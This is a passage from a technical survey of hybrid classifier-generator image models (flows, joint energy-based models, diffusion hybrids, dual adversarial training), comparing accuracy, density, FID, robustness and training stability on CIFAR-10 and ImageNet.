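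Some of the apparent loss in density also comes from training. With the density objective alone, the residual architecture reached 3.28 bits per dimension, compared with 3.39 for the hybrid at λ = 1, a difference of about 340 bits per image. A conflict between the objectives could not produce a difference this large, at least on the training data, because the hybrid could use the density-only solution and give all ten labels equal probability, with a classification loss of only 3.3 bits per image. Incomplete optimization is a more plausible cause. Perugachi-Diaz and colleagues report that after 400 epochs, neither accuracy nor density had converged for their hybrid at λ = 1. At λ = 1/D, accuracy had levelled off but density was still improving.

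### A separate part of the features for the label

The flows of Fetaya and colleagues give each class its own Gaussian in feature space and classify by Bayes' rule, without a separate classifier. The basic version maximizes log p(x|y), which is equivalent to λ = 1 when the class frequencies are fixed. The reweighted version corresponds almost exactly to λ = 1/D.

A third version gives the label its own subspace to reduce the loss of density that reweighting causes. It splits the features into a small part, with one coordinate per class, and a large remainder. The small part serves as the logits, and for an image of class 3 the distribution of this part is centred on a vector with a 1 in the third position and 0 elsewhere. The remainder follows a bell curve whose mean and variance can depend on the label and the small part. Training can then put extra weight on classification in a few coordinates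 without requiring thousands of others to separate the classes.

This version reached 84.0% accuracy at 3.53 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, so it was slightly better on both measures than reweighting alone. However, it recovered only 0.01 of the 0.07 bits per dimension that reweighting had cost. It worked better on MNIST:

| Version | MNIST accuracy | MNIST bits per dim. | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits per dim. |
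|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Reweighted | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Separate subspace | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

One likely reason the remedy is only partial is that the split happens at the end of the network, so the earlier layers still compute both parts and remain subject to both objectives. Fetaya and colleagues also tried bell curves with heavier tails, a form of label smoothing, and a combination with adversarial training. The heavier tails made no significant difference, and the combination with adversarial training was very hard to train.

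Fetaya and colleagues padded the images with channels of random noise, so their density figures are not exactly comparable with those of other flows. Even so, moving from λ = 1 to 1/D worsened their result by only 0.07 bits per dimension, compared with 0.62 for Chen and colleagues' coupling network with channel mixing. The two groups attached the label to the flow in different ways and used different network sizes and training schedules, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

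Fetaya and colleagues also ran a smaller test on PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model that predicts an image one pixel at a time. Without a classification term, it modelled density better than the flow, at 3.05 bits per dimension, but was a much worse classifier, with only 25.5% accuracy. With a classification term, it reached 85.8% accuracy at 3.34 bits per dimension, or about 890 more bits per image. That term had a thousand times more weight than in the reweighted flow. They report no settings in between, so a smaller weight might have given a better compromise.

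### When labels are scarce

All the sweeps above used a label for every training image. A density term can also learn from unlabelled images, and it can then raise accuracy instead of lowering it. With 1,000 labelled MNIST images, the hybrid of Nalisnick and colleagues had an error of 6.61%. Adding the rest of the training set without labels reduced it to 0.99%, close to the 0.73% they obtained with all the labels. On SVHN, the error fell from 19.26% to 5.90%.

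The density term wasn't the only thing that helped. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained the classifier to make confident predictions on the unlabelled images, and used virtual adversarial training on them, which makes predictions stable under small changes to the input. They say that virtual adversarial training helped, but they don't report how well the two techniques work without the density term.

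Ohtsubo, Matsukawa and Suzuki (2021) ran a cleaner test in *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification with Deep Invertible Hybrid Models*. Their flow has to recognize new classes from five examples of each, which it does by averaging the examples' features and assigning a test image to the class with the nearest average. They trained it on 50 labelled classes of everyday photographs from mini-ImageNet, plus unlabelled images from the same and other classes, and varied only the weight on the density.

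Intermediate weights gave better accuracy and log-loss than a weight of 0 or 1. The useful weights were small, as in the other flow experiments. The search covered values up to 0.0001, which is about 2/D for the images used. On a set of face photographs with no unlabelled images, the best weight on the validation data was 0. So where the density did help, at least part of the benefit probably came from the unlabelled images.

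### Eleven energy-based models

Energy-based hybrids, which read a density from a classifier's logits, don't need invertible layers. This allowed Chang Ortega and colleagues to run a sweep in 2026 with Wide ResNets, a standard type of image classifier. They trained 11 models with a mixing coefficient α that rose from 0 (classification only) to 1 (generation only) in steps of 0.1. The objective to maximize was

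α · (‖∇L_D‖ / ‖∇L_G‖) · L_G + (1 − α) · L_D,

where L_D is the average log p(y|x), L_G is the average log p(x), and ‖∇L‖ is the length of a term's gradient with respect to the network's parameters.

The ratio scales the generative gradient to the same length as the discriminative one, so both have equal influence on each update at α = 0.5. Without this scaling, α would not reflect their relative influence. For example, if the generative gradient were 100 times longer, the two would balance at an α of about 0.01, and ten of the 11 models would be mostly or entirely generative.

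The rescaling also means that α can't be converted into λ. Training recomputes the ratio at every step, so a fixed α corresponds to a changing weight on the density. As the classifier fits its labels, its gradient shrinks, and the generative term shrinks with it. Training with α = 0.5 is therefore not equivalent to training on the joint likelihood, and the results shouldn't be plotted on the same curve as those of the flows.

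Chang Ortega and colleagues tested which balance between the objectives makes a network most like human vision. On all six of their benchmarks, the best model was between the extremes. The best weight was about 0.3 for diagnostic features, the parts of an image that people find useful for recognizing an object. It was 0.8 for response uncertainty, which measures how closely a model's label probabilities match the spread of answers people give for the same CIFAR-10 image. It was around 0.5 or 0.6 for the other four benchmarks, which covered gloss, the similarity of distorted image patches, the choice between shape and texture, and whether models and people misclassify the same altered images.

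The comparison with α = 1 is of limited value because at least three of the six benchmarks depend on class predictions. A purely generative model is trained without labels, so its class outputs are arbitrary and it could hardly have done best on those benchmarks. The gloss benchmark is fairer because the researchers fitted a new linear classifier to the generative model's features, and an intermediate model still matched human ratings best. Most benchmarks used two training runs per value of α, so the exact position of each peak is uncertain.

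In the gloss experiment, lighting and the height of the bumps on a surface were easiest to recover with linear methods from models in the middle of the range. The labels concerned only gloss, so a classifier had no need to keep this information. If generative training simply preserved more detail, these properties should have been easiest to recover from the most generative model. A moderate amount of label training may organize detail irrelevant to the labels so that it is easier to access, although this test can't separate accessible information from information that is merely present.

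These experiments don't measure how well the models generate. Chang Ortega and colleagues plot classification accuracy at each α, but they show sample images rather than giving an FID for each model. In the gloss experiment, generated surfaces generally looked more plausible as α increased, but the models' judgements were most like people's at intermediate values.

Similarity to humans doesn't measure reliability either. The benchmark on altered images uses error consistency, which measures how much more often than chance a model and a person are right and wrong on the same images. Two observers who are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of images by chance. If they agree on 88%, their score is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, which is close to the 0.39 typical of two people. Two observers who are each 60% accurate can get the same score while making four times as many errors. The shape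 benchmark has a similar limitation because its images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, so preferring shape makes a model more like humans but not more correct.

### How far the results extend beyond small flows

For flows on CIFAR-10, accuracy falls only slightly over a long range of density weights, then drops steeply. A weight around 1/D lowers accuracy by one to three points and gives a usable density. Most of the accuracy is lost between that weight and 1, but these experiments tested too few weights to locate the drop. On SVHN, most of the drop must occur above 10/D, because the hybrid model of Nalisnick and colleagues was still about 93% accurate at that weight. A low weight avoids the steep drop but makes the density model somewhat worse.

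It is much less clear whether the flat section would stay as flat at higher accuracy. Fetaya and colleagues describe even their improved CIFAR-10 accuracies as far from the state of the art. Losing two points of accuracy raises the number of errors by a fifth at 90% but doubles it at 98%. The flow experiments also used small images, at most 80 pixels wide, and none varied the size of the network along with the weight. This omission is important because the text classifiers in the theory section behaved differently with one layer than with twelve.

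*Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) describes a generative classifier, built on a close relative of diffusion models, that outperformed the flows. When it appeared, it had the best accuracy and the best likelihood of any generative classifier on CIFAR-10, and a deeper version reached 3.08 bits per dimension with the same accuracy. The limits of the older flows therefore don't apply to generative classifiers in general. However, a single strong result doesn't show how much accuracy or density the model's designers could have gained by giving up the other. Measuring that would require a sweep like those above on a modern diffusion model, with enough training at every weight for both objectives to converge.

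## Joint energy-based models: a density read from a classifier's logits

The networks in Chang Ortega and colleagues' sweep use a 2019 method that Grathwohl and colleagues named the joint energy-based model (JEM). JEM changes an ordinary classifier less than the other hybrids do.

### Using the free constant in the logits

Let f(x)[y] be the logit for label y when the input is x. The softmax function gives

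p(y|x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ exp(f(x)[y′]),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. A constant added to every logit cancels in this fraction, even if the constant differs from one input to the next. As *ZeroPoint* (2026) explains, it leaves every training gradient unchanged as well.

To make this free constant carry a density, Grathwohl and colleagues define the joint distribution as

p(x,y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z,

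where Z is one constant for the whole model, the total of exp(f(x)[y]) over all labels and all possible inputs. Adding up the labels gives the density of the input alone:

p(x) = Σ exp(f(x)[y]) / Z.

Dividing p(x,y) by p(x) cancels Z and returns the softmax formula, so the classifier is unchanged. The log-sum-exp, LSE(x), is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Thus log p(x) = LSE(x) − log Z, and the energy E(x) is −LSE(x).

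Suppose a network with three classes produces the logits (2, 0, 0) for one image and (12, 10, 10) for another. Both images get a 79% probability of belonging to the first class. But the exponentiated logits add up to 9.4 for the first image and about 207,000 for the second, so the log-sum-exp values are 2.24 and 12.24. This difference has no meaning in an ordinary classifier, but in a JEM it means that the second image has a density about 22,000 times higher.

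In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) point out that one energy function can define both a joint and a conditional distribution, which differ only in the normalising constant. On CIFAR-10, normalising p(y|x) means adding up ten numbers, while normalising p(x) would require a term for every possible image, about 10^7,398 of them at this size. A JEM therefore gives only relative densities. We can't compare the log-sum-exp values of two separately trained models, because each model has its own normalising constant Z.

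### One training step

Every classifier has a log-sum-exp for every input, but it becomes a useful density only if training makes it one. Grathwohl and colleagues maximize log p(y|x) + log p(x), with a nominal weight of 1 on each term. The first term is the usual cross-entropy objective, and its gradient is exact. The second equals LSE(x) − log Z. Differentiating Z adds up the gradients for all possible inputs, each weighted by exp(LSE), and dividing by Z turns those weights into the model's own probabilities. So the gradient of log Z is an average over inputs x′ drawn from the model, and

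∇ log p(x) = ∇ LSE(x) − average of ∇ LSE(x′).

So training raises the scores of real images and lowers the scores of images the model generates. If the model generates blurry green images more often than they appear in the data, their scores fall. Once the samples and the data have the same distribution, the two effects cancel on average.

The hard part is drawing the samples. Langevin dynamics starts from some image and repeatedly applies

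x ← x + (a/2) ∇LSE(x) + noise,

where the gradient is now with respect to the pixels and the noise has variance a. The gradient moves the image towards higher density, and the noise stops it from simply settling on the nearest peak. If the step size a shrinks on a suitable schedule, the images follow the model's distribution in the limit of infinitely many steps.

Starting from random noise at every update would take many steps, so Grathwohl and colleagues keep a replay buffer of 10,000 partly finished images. The method is a form of persistent contrastive divergence. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (2021) describes the basic idea: each chain of steps continues from where the previous training update left it. One update then goes as follows:

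1. Compute the cross-entropy on a batch of labelled images.
2. Draw a batch from the buffer, replacing each image with uniform noise with a probability of 5%.
3. Apply 20 Langevin steps to every image in that batch.
4. Change the network's parameters to reduce the cross-entropy, raise the average log-sum-exp of the real images and lower that of the samples.
5. Put the samples back in the buffer.

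The generative loss in the original pseudocode has the wrong sign if training minimizes the total loss, so anyone implementing from it should check the signs.

### Why 20 steps give a biased gradient

After 20 steps an image still depends on where its chain started, so the samples do not follow the distribution that the gradient formula requires. The buffer reduces this problem because a chain with a 5% chance of restarting at each visit gets 20 visits on average, or 400 steps. But with batches of 64, the network is updated about 156 times between visits. According to *Uniform-in-time convergence bounds for Persistent Contrastive Divergence algorithms* (2025), mixing sampling steps with parameter updates biases the estimate, and persistent chains rely on the assumption that a small change in the parameters changes the distribution only slightly.

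Grathwohl and colleagues also changed the balance between gradient and noise, multiplying the gradient by 1 and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, on pixel values between −1 and 1. With that much noise, the exact method would multiply the gradient by 0.00005. They explain that at the correct ratio the noise overwhelms the gradient whenever the steps are large enough to be useful, and they acknowledge that their version is no longer a valid sampler.

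On CIFAR-10, images from young chains were almost always frogs, and images from old chains were almost always cars. If the chains had reached the model's distribution, the mix of classes would not depend on the chains' age.

Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, had already found that this kind of training can teach a network to turn noise into a realistic image within the number of sampling steps used in training, even if its energy function describes the data badly. (MCMC, or Markov chain Monte Carlo, is the family of sampling methods that includes Langevin dynamics.) When they ran the chains for much longer, the images became oversaturated and unrealistic, and their energy fell far below that of real photographs. Most of the model's probability was therefore on images that look nothing like the data. They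 concluded that such a model should not be called an approximate density.

Nijkamp and colleagues' study predates JEM, but the models they examined included an energy-based model by Du and Mordatch, whose sampling method Grathwohl and colleagues largely adopted. Nijkamp and colleagues did train networks whose long-run samples stayed realistic, but this required carefully matched noise and 500 sampling steps per update with persistent chains, or about 20,000 when starting from noise.

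Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *No MCMC for me*, measured how much MCMC-based training harms a model whose likelihood they could compute. They trained a normalizing flow on MNIST digits with persistent contrastive divergence, as if its normalizing constant were unknown. The average log-likelihood was −4,207, compared with −791 under exact maximum likelihood. The images in the training chains looked like digits, but exact samples from the same flow did not. This check is not possible for a JEM, since neither its likelihood nor exact samples are available, and good-looking images from the buffer are weak evidence that its density is right.

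### Why the label term stays separate

The joint likelihood also splits into log p(x|y) + log p(y), the form a generative classifier would use. This would give the same objective if sampling were perfect, but the choice matters a great deal when sampling is biased, because with this split every gradient that trains the network on labels depends on the sampler. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained a JEM this way, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 30.1%, compared with 92.9% for their preferred version.

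The arithmetic from the theory section makes this collapse less surprising. An error of about 20 bits in one class's density can change the predicted class, and a flow trained by persistent chains can be wrong by thousands of bits. Keeping log p(y|x) as a separate term gives the classifier an exact training signal, however poor the samples are. The drawback is that high accuracy is no longer evidence of the density's quality.

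Sharing a single constant Z across classes also matters. In Du and Mordatch's model, each class has its own unknown constant, so values of p(x|y) are not comparable between classes. Grathwohl and colleagues attribute that model's low accuracy to this.

### Accuracy and image quality on CIFAR-10

The classifier in these experiments is a 28-layer Wide ResNet. The table compares the JEM with other hybrids and specialists of the time. SNGAN is a generative adversarial network, and NCSN is a forerunner of today's diffusion models.

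| Model | Accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9% | 38.4 |
| JEM trained on p(x\|y) | 30.1% | 61.8 |
| Du and Mordatch's energy-based model | 49.1% | 37.9 |
| Residual flow of Chen and colleagues | 70.3% | 46.4 |
| Standard Wide ResNet | 95.8% | – |
| SNGAN | – | 25.5 |
| NCSN | – | 25.3 |

The JEM was far more accurate than the earlier hybrids, and its FID was close to the best of theirs. It was clearly worse at generating than the specialist generative models. Its accuracy was 2.9 percentage points below the standard classifier's, but most of this difference has another cause.

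Grathwohl and colleagues removed batch normalisation from the network. This common technique rescales a layer's features using their mean and variance over the current batch, so an image's logits depend on the other images in the batch, and its density would too. Removing it lowers accuracy even without a generative term:

| Data | Classifier with batch normalisation | Classifier without it | JEM |
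|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| SVHN | 97.7% | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | – | 74.2% | 72.2% |

The generative term accounts for at most 0.7 of the 2.9 points of accuracy lost on CIFAR-10. It lowered accuracy by 2 points on CIFAR-100 and did not lower it on SVHN.

Whether the rest of the accuracy loss is due to generative training depends on whether the recipe works with batch normalisation. Grathwohl and colleagues say in a footnote that they later got it to work, but give no details. When Yang and Ji (2021) added it to the original recipe in *JEM++*, they got neither high accuracy nor realistic images. They attribute this to starting the sampling chains from uniform noise, whose statistics are very different from those of photographs. Starting the chains from blurred class averages instead let them use batch normalisation, and their improved version came closer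 to the standard classifier's accuracy. Part of the loss therefore comes from how the original recipe samples, and better sampling can reduce it.

### Why equal weights cost so little accuracy

JEM's small loss in accuracy seems to contradict the flow experiments. With a density weight of 1, the flows were only 68% to 76% accurate on CIFAR-10. JEM's nominal density weight is also 1, but its accuracy stays near 93%.

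The altered sampler is a likely explanation. Its gradient is 20,000 times too strong relative to the noise. If it took enough steps, and they were small enough, it would draw from a much sharper density, proportional to exp(20,000 × LSE(x)). For that density, the log-likelihood gradient is 20,000 times the difference used to train a JEM. The generative term therefore acts like a density weight of 1/20,000, or about 0.15/D for a CIFAR-10 image with D = 3,072 coordinates. The flows lost only a few points of accuracy at weights of about that size.

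This comparison is rough, because 20 coarse steps do not reach the sharper density either. But it fits what happened when Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues replaced the Langevin sampler with a generator network. Equal weights then gave an accuracy of 76.1%, and they had to give classification 100 times as much weight to reach 93.2%. A nominal weight is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the gradient was estimated. The original JEM result is good evidence that a classifier can learn to produce recognizable images with little loss of accuracy, but not that it can maximize the full joint likelihood with equally little loss.

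### Which images went into the scores

A JEM has no computable likelihood, so Grathwohl and colleagues could not report bits per dimension. They used FID and the Inception Score instead. The Inception Score is higher when a pretrained classifier labels each generated image confidently and the images together cover many classes.

According to their appendix, they pooled the replay buffers from five points late in training and kept the 10% of images with the highest p(y|x), the ones their own classifier labelled most confidently. This selection particularly helps the Inception Score, which is higher when images are classified confidently. The selected images scored 8.76, and the full pool scored 7.79, below SNGAN's 8.59. The appendix gives no FID for unselected images, so we can't tell how much selection affected the reported FID of 38.4.

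FIDs from different papers are also hard to compare. Glow, another flow, had a published FID of 48.9 but scored 107 on the code that gave the JEM 38.4. The table above uses a published FID for the flow of Chen and colleagues, so the JEM's lead over the flows may be larger than the table suggests, even if the selection improved the JEM's score.

Ranking the generated images by density gives a very different selection from ranking them by classifier confidence. The 100 images with the highest density were all cars. Within a class, the highest-density images had a centred object on a white background, while the lowest-density images had colourful backgrounds such as forests. Density in this model partly measures class and background, which matters if it is used as a typicality score.

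### Cost and divergence

Each Langevin step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, roughly as much computation as one training step of an ordinary classifier. With 20 steps per update, training takes about 20 times as long. Grathwohl and colleagues describe the overhead as small in their abstract, but later call training at this scale "orders of magnitude slower than training a classifier". Their models took about 36 hours to train on a single GPU.

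The researchers could have used more reliable samples, but this would have taken more computation. Without persistent chains, training needed at least 80 sampling steps to be stable, and even those models eventually diverged. The buffer cut this to 20 steps, but training became less stable.

When a run diverges, the loss explodes and the network stops working as a classifier. Grathwohl and colleagues trace this to occasional images in the buffer with unusually high energy, which produce gradients orders of magnitude larger than the others. A single update from such an image can ruin the network. They tried limiting the size of the gradients, limiting the energies and skipping unusual images, but found no fix that left accuracy and image quality intact. Instead, they restarted from a saved copy with a new random seed, lowered the learning rate or doubled the number of steps to 40.

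Other groups had the same trouble. Yang and Ji found that training with the official code regularly diverged before epoch 60, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues had to restart training several times and quadruple the number of steps to finish. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022) describes high instability at 20 steps. These failures make it hard to compare hybrids fairly, because the final model depends on when someone restarted the run and what they changed.

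### A replication in 2026

In the most careful test of the original recipe, *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation*, Knopov (2026) trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with two random seeds. (SGLD, or stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, is the sampler described above.) Knopov used 40 steps per update from the start because that setting had rescued some of the original runs.

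Accuracy stayed close to the original 92.9%, with the two runs reaching 92.88% and 92.45% at the last saved checkpoint before divergence. The FID was worse, at 44.46 and 45.02. Knopov suggests that shorter training may be partly responsible, because his runs collapsed before the planned 150 epochs. Image selection could be another reason, since he scored all 10,000 images in the buffer, whereas the original figure came from the most confidently classified tenth of a larger pool.

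He also generated images from uniform noise with 1,000 steps. Their FID was about 53, compared with 44.46 for images from the same network's buffer. The buffered images developed alongside the network over many updates, and the finished network cannot fully reproduce them from scratch. Grathwohl and colleagues had treated buffered images and images generated from noise as equivalent because every chain in the buffer once started from noise.

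Both runs appeared healthy until they diverged, at epochs 116 and 122. Two more runs with a different sampler diverged at epochs 115 and 132. In the two runs whose logs covered the collapse, the average log-sum-exp fell from about 0.3 to −37 and −38 for the buffer images but moved by only about 1 for the real images. Test accuracy dropped to between 12% and 24%. This pattern fits the explanation that bad images in the buffer start the collapse, but Knopov had not kept the batch-by-batch records that could prove it. The learning rate was already at its lowest scheduled value each time, so lowering it on the original schedule does not prevent the problem.

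The other sampler replaced half of the noisy steps with noise-free gradient steps, at the same computational cost. It adapted a method that works well for diffusion models, where the noise level falls gradually during sampling. A JEM has only one noise level, so the theory behind the method no longer applies. The sampler did not detectably improve training, and images generated with it from scratch had an FID about 5 points worse.

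Two runs per sampler can't rule out a small difference. Each run took 27 to 31 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and Knopov estimates that a comparison with enough statistical power would need about 12 runs per sampler, or 680 GPU-hours in total. He expects a real fix to require a structural change, such as a different kind of sampling or a combination with diffusion.

There is also little evidence that the original recipe works on anything but images. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that researchers have developed and tested JEMs almost exclusively on images. In one exception, Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues trained JEMs on tables of measurements, with ten labelled examples per class and the rest unlabelled. On a crop data set, the original recipe reached 18.5% accuracy, while a classifier trained on the labelled examples alone reached 87.8%. On MNIST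 digits, fed to the network as plain lists of numbers, the figures were 10.2% and 91.0%. Their own version, with a generator network, beat the plain classifier on both data sets, so the Langevin training probably caused the failure, not the reading of a density from the logits.

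## Benchmark results of later hybrids

Hybrids built since 2019 have come much closer to specialised classifiers and generators than the original JEM did. Most still derive a density from a classifier's logits but train the network differently.

### Steadier Langevin training

JEM++ (Yang and Ji, 2021) kept JEM's Langevin sampler but started the chains from blurred class averages. It also limited how far an image could move in one step, which made training more stable, and cut redundant gradient calculations, which made training faster. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from JEM's 92.9% to 94.1%, but FID improved only slightly, from 38.4 to 38.0.

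Its successor from 2022, SADA-JEM, produced much better images. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists its accuracy as 95.5% and its FID as 9.41. SADA-JEM uses sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours parameters for which nearby values also give a low loss. It also trains the generative term on images without data augmentation. Classifiers often train on randomly shifted copies of each image, and the shifts leave black borders that don't harm a classifier but that a generative model learns to reproduce. The two objectives therefore needed different training images, which is easier to fix than a conflict over features.

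### A classifier whose gradient removes noise

A JEM models images at a single noise level. *EGC* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2023) trained a similar energy function at many noise levels, as diffusion models do. Its network takes a noisy image and outputs one logit per class, and the log-sum-exp of the logits gives the log density of noisy images up to a constant.

Training adds noise of size s to a scaled-down clean image, giving x = a·x₀ + s·ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Given x₀, the gradient of the log density at x is −ε/s, which points from the noisy image back towards the clean one. Because ε is known during training, the loss can penalise the squared distance between this target and the gradient of the log-sum-exp with respect to the pixels, up to a scaling factor. The constant Z disappears because it does not depend on x. Training needs no samples from the model, which avoids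 the biased sampling that made JEMs unstable. A cross-entropy loss on the same noisy images trains the classifier. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and takes 1,000 denoising steps, each with a forward and a backward pass.

On CIFAR-10, EGC reached 95.9% accuracy and an FID of 3.30. A Wide ResNet of similar size was 95.6% accurate, and DDPM, an early diffusion model, had an FID of 3.17. Training with labels improved EGC's image generation. Adding the classification loss lowered the FID from 5.36 to 3.49, even without using labels to steer the sampling. On CIFAR-100, EGC was 77.9% accurate, compared with 79.5% for the Wide ResNet.

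EGC was also trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Random cropping raised accuracy from 72.5% to 78.9% and improved the FID from 6.77 to 6.05, so the same version was best at both classification and generation. That version works on compressed images from a separately trained autoencoder, so it is not quite a single network.

Another diffusion hybrid from 2023, by Deja and colleagues, attaches a classifier to the encoder of a diffusion model. Yin and colleagues list its CIFAR-10 accuracy as 96.4% and its FID as 6.4.

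### One flow for images and labels

In Joint Flow Matching, McAlister and Szymanski's 2026 design, the image goes from noise at time 0 to data at time 1 during training, while its label goes from data to noise. At times in between, each is a weighted average of its two endpoints. The network receives the pair at a random time and learns the direction in which each part is moving. The design does not use an energy function. McAlister and Szymanski credit Caetano and colleagues with proposing the same mechanism under the name Symmetrical Flow Matching.

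To classify an image, McAlister and Szymanski pair it with random label noise at time 1 and follow the predicted directions back to time 0 in 20 steps. They repeat this ten times, take the most common answer and use the fraction of runs that gave it as the confidence. One prediction therefore takes 200 passes through the network, compared with one for an ordinary classifier.

The design is meant to make the classifier and the generator agree, not to achieve record scores. McAlister and Szymanski prove, under certain assumptions and only for continuous labels, that the two are conditionals of the same joint distribution. That distribution can still be wrong, but its errors become easier to inspect. They turned test photographs back into noise and regenerated them under other labels. In one case, changing the label to ship or truck also replaced a plain background with one that had a horizon,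 which suggests that the model associates those classes with their backgrounds. They inspected such examples by eye and did not measure how reliably the method finds shortcuts like this.

### Why robust classifiers have image-like gradients

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way to find one, repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, moving the image back whenever it exceeds a fixed distance from the original. A common limit on this distance for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to pixel values between 0 and 1. If spread evenly, a change of this size shifts each value by about 2 of 255 brightness levels. Adversarial training applies such an attack to the training images and trains the classifier to label the altered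 versions correctly.

Suppose an image has two features. The faint one is always +0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs. The prominent one is +2 or −2, and its sign matches the label 95% of the time. An ordinary classifier can use the faint feature and always be right, but an attack of size 0.5 can reverse that feature's sign and make the classifier always wrong. The same attack is too small to reverse the prominent feature, so adversarial training pushes the classifier to use that one instead, and accuracy on unaltered images falls to 95%.

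Changing an image along the gradient of an ordinary classifier's cat logit strengthens faint patterns, and the result looks like noise. In a robust classifier, only visible features move the logit much, so the same procedure adds ears and fur. Yin and colleagues credit Santurkar and colleagues (2019) with showing that one robust classifier can generate and repair images this way. An adversarially trained classifier with no generative objective had an FID of 28.4 on CIFAR-10, better than JEM's, although its samples started from unrelated photographs rather than noise.

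There is a more formal link to energy-based models. The classification loss can be written as

−log p(y|x) = LSE(x) − f(x)[y],

so an attack has to raise the log-sum-exp relative to the logit of the true class. Yin and colleagues cite an analysis by Mirza and colleagues, which found that attacks both raise the log-sum-exp and lower the true logit. The altered images then have a higher density under the model than the real ones. JEM's Langevin samples are similar, because gradient steps have also moved them to places where the model's density may be too high. Training on either kind of image can correct such errors, but adversarial examples do so only close to real images.

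Generative training gives a classifier much less robustness than adversarial training does. Under attacks of size 0.5, JEM was 40.5% accurate and the adversarially trained classifier 75.7%. SADA-JEM was more accurate and better at generating than JEM, but its robust accuracy was only 31.9%. On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues' curves show that EGC resists attacks better than JEM and an ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, however, Yin and colleagues list EGC's robust accuracy as 13.6%, compared with 40.0% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a much smaller network. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) also concludes that JEMs are significantly less robust than adversarially trained classifiers.

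JEM also failed to separate CIFAR-10 test images from uniform noise when the classifier's confidence was used as the score. The AUROC was 0.118, which means that JEM was more confident about the noise than about the real image in about 88% of pairs. JEM can give an image a low density and still classify it confidently, because the generative term lowers the total score of unrealistic images without making the class probabilities more even. For example, the logits (−20, −30, −30) have a very low log-sum-exp, but the softmax still gives the first class a probability of 99.99%.

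### Replacing Langevin sampling with attacks

Yin and colleagues' method, dual adversarial training, uses attacks for both objectives. The classification half is ordinary adversarial training. The generative half works as follows:

1. Take a photograph from outside the data set and choose a class at random.
2. Move the photograph up to T steps in the direction that raises the logit of that class, with no limit on the total distance.
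3. Treat 1/(1 + exp(−LSE(x))) as the probability that an image is real, and train the network to make it high for training images and low for the altered photographs.

JEM's training lowers the scores of generated images with the same force however low they already are, whereas in dual adversarial training the force weakens as the scores fall. At a score (log-sum-exp) of −20, the gradient from a generated image has a weight of about two billionths. Knopov's failed JEM runs produced even lower scores.

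Adversarial training of the classifier also stabilises the generative half by limiting how sharply the logits change with the pixels. When Yin and colleagues trained the classifier without it, the gradients grew by orders of magnitude. With the full method, none of their 15 repeat runs diverged.

However, the network no longer learns a density. If the attacks were perfect and the network had unlimited capacity, training would give every realistic image a log-sum-exp of exactly 0. The score would then separate realistic images from unrealistic ones, but not common images from rare ones. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but suggest that in practice a limited number of attack steps captures some of the variation.

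Without Langevin sampling, training became stable and scaled to 256-pixel ImageNet photographs, while the Langevin-trained JEMs had stayed at 32 pixels. This is a better argument for dropping the sampler than the method's FID of about 9 on CIFAR-10, which Knopov cites as evidence that Langevin sampling is what limits JEMs. SADA-JEM reached almost the same FID with Langevin sampling.

A related method, EB-JDAT, is designed to align the energies of clean, adversarial and generated images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* reports state-of-the-art robustness for it with accuracy close to the original, but the tests covered only subsets of ImageNet.

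### What the better samples cost

On ImageNet, dual adversarial training gave a ResNet-50 an FID of 6.87, slightly better than the 6.95 of BigGAN-deep, a generative adversarial network from 2018. The larger ConvNeXt-L reached 3.29. The accuracy figures contradict the conclusion in an earlier version of the paper, *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (2025), that hybrids are "no longer a compromise in either generative quality or classification performance".

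Joint training reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy from 64.9%, with adversarial training alone, to 61.3%. A version with more attack steps improved the FID to 5.28 but reduced accuracy to 56.0%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 65.8% in one version and 60.1% in another. The loss was smaller for the ConvNeXt-L, from 78.3% to 75.8%, and on CIFAR-10, from 92.4% to 91.9%. The robust classifiers had already lost some accuracy before generative training began, and on CIFAR-10 they were about three points below an ordinary Wide ResNet.

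A moderate amount of generative training does not seem to reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Yin and colleagues added the generative loss without changing the data augmentation, the FID improved from 33.0 to 15.4 and accuracy rose from 92.3% to 92.7%. Accuracy fell when they tried to get better samples, first with milder augmentation for the generative term and then with more attack steps. Similarly, the flows lost little accuracy until the density had a large weight.

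Calibration suffered more than accuracy, except on CIFAR-10, where the hybrid had a lower calibration error than the adversarially trained classifier, 1.7% compared with 3.4%. The hybrids were overconfident on CIFAR-100, where the error rose from 4.2% to 18.4%, and on ImageNet, where the ResNet-50's error rose from 9.2% to 15.0%, or to 24.6% with more steps.

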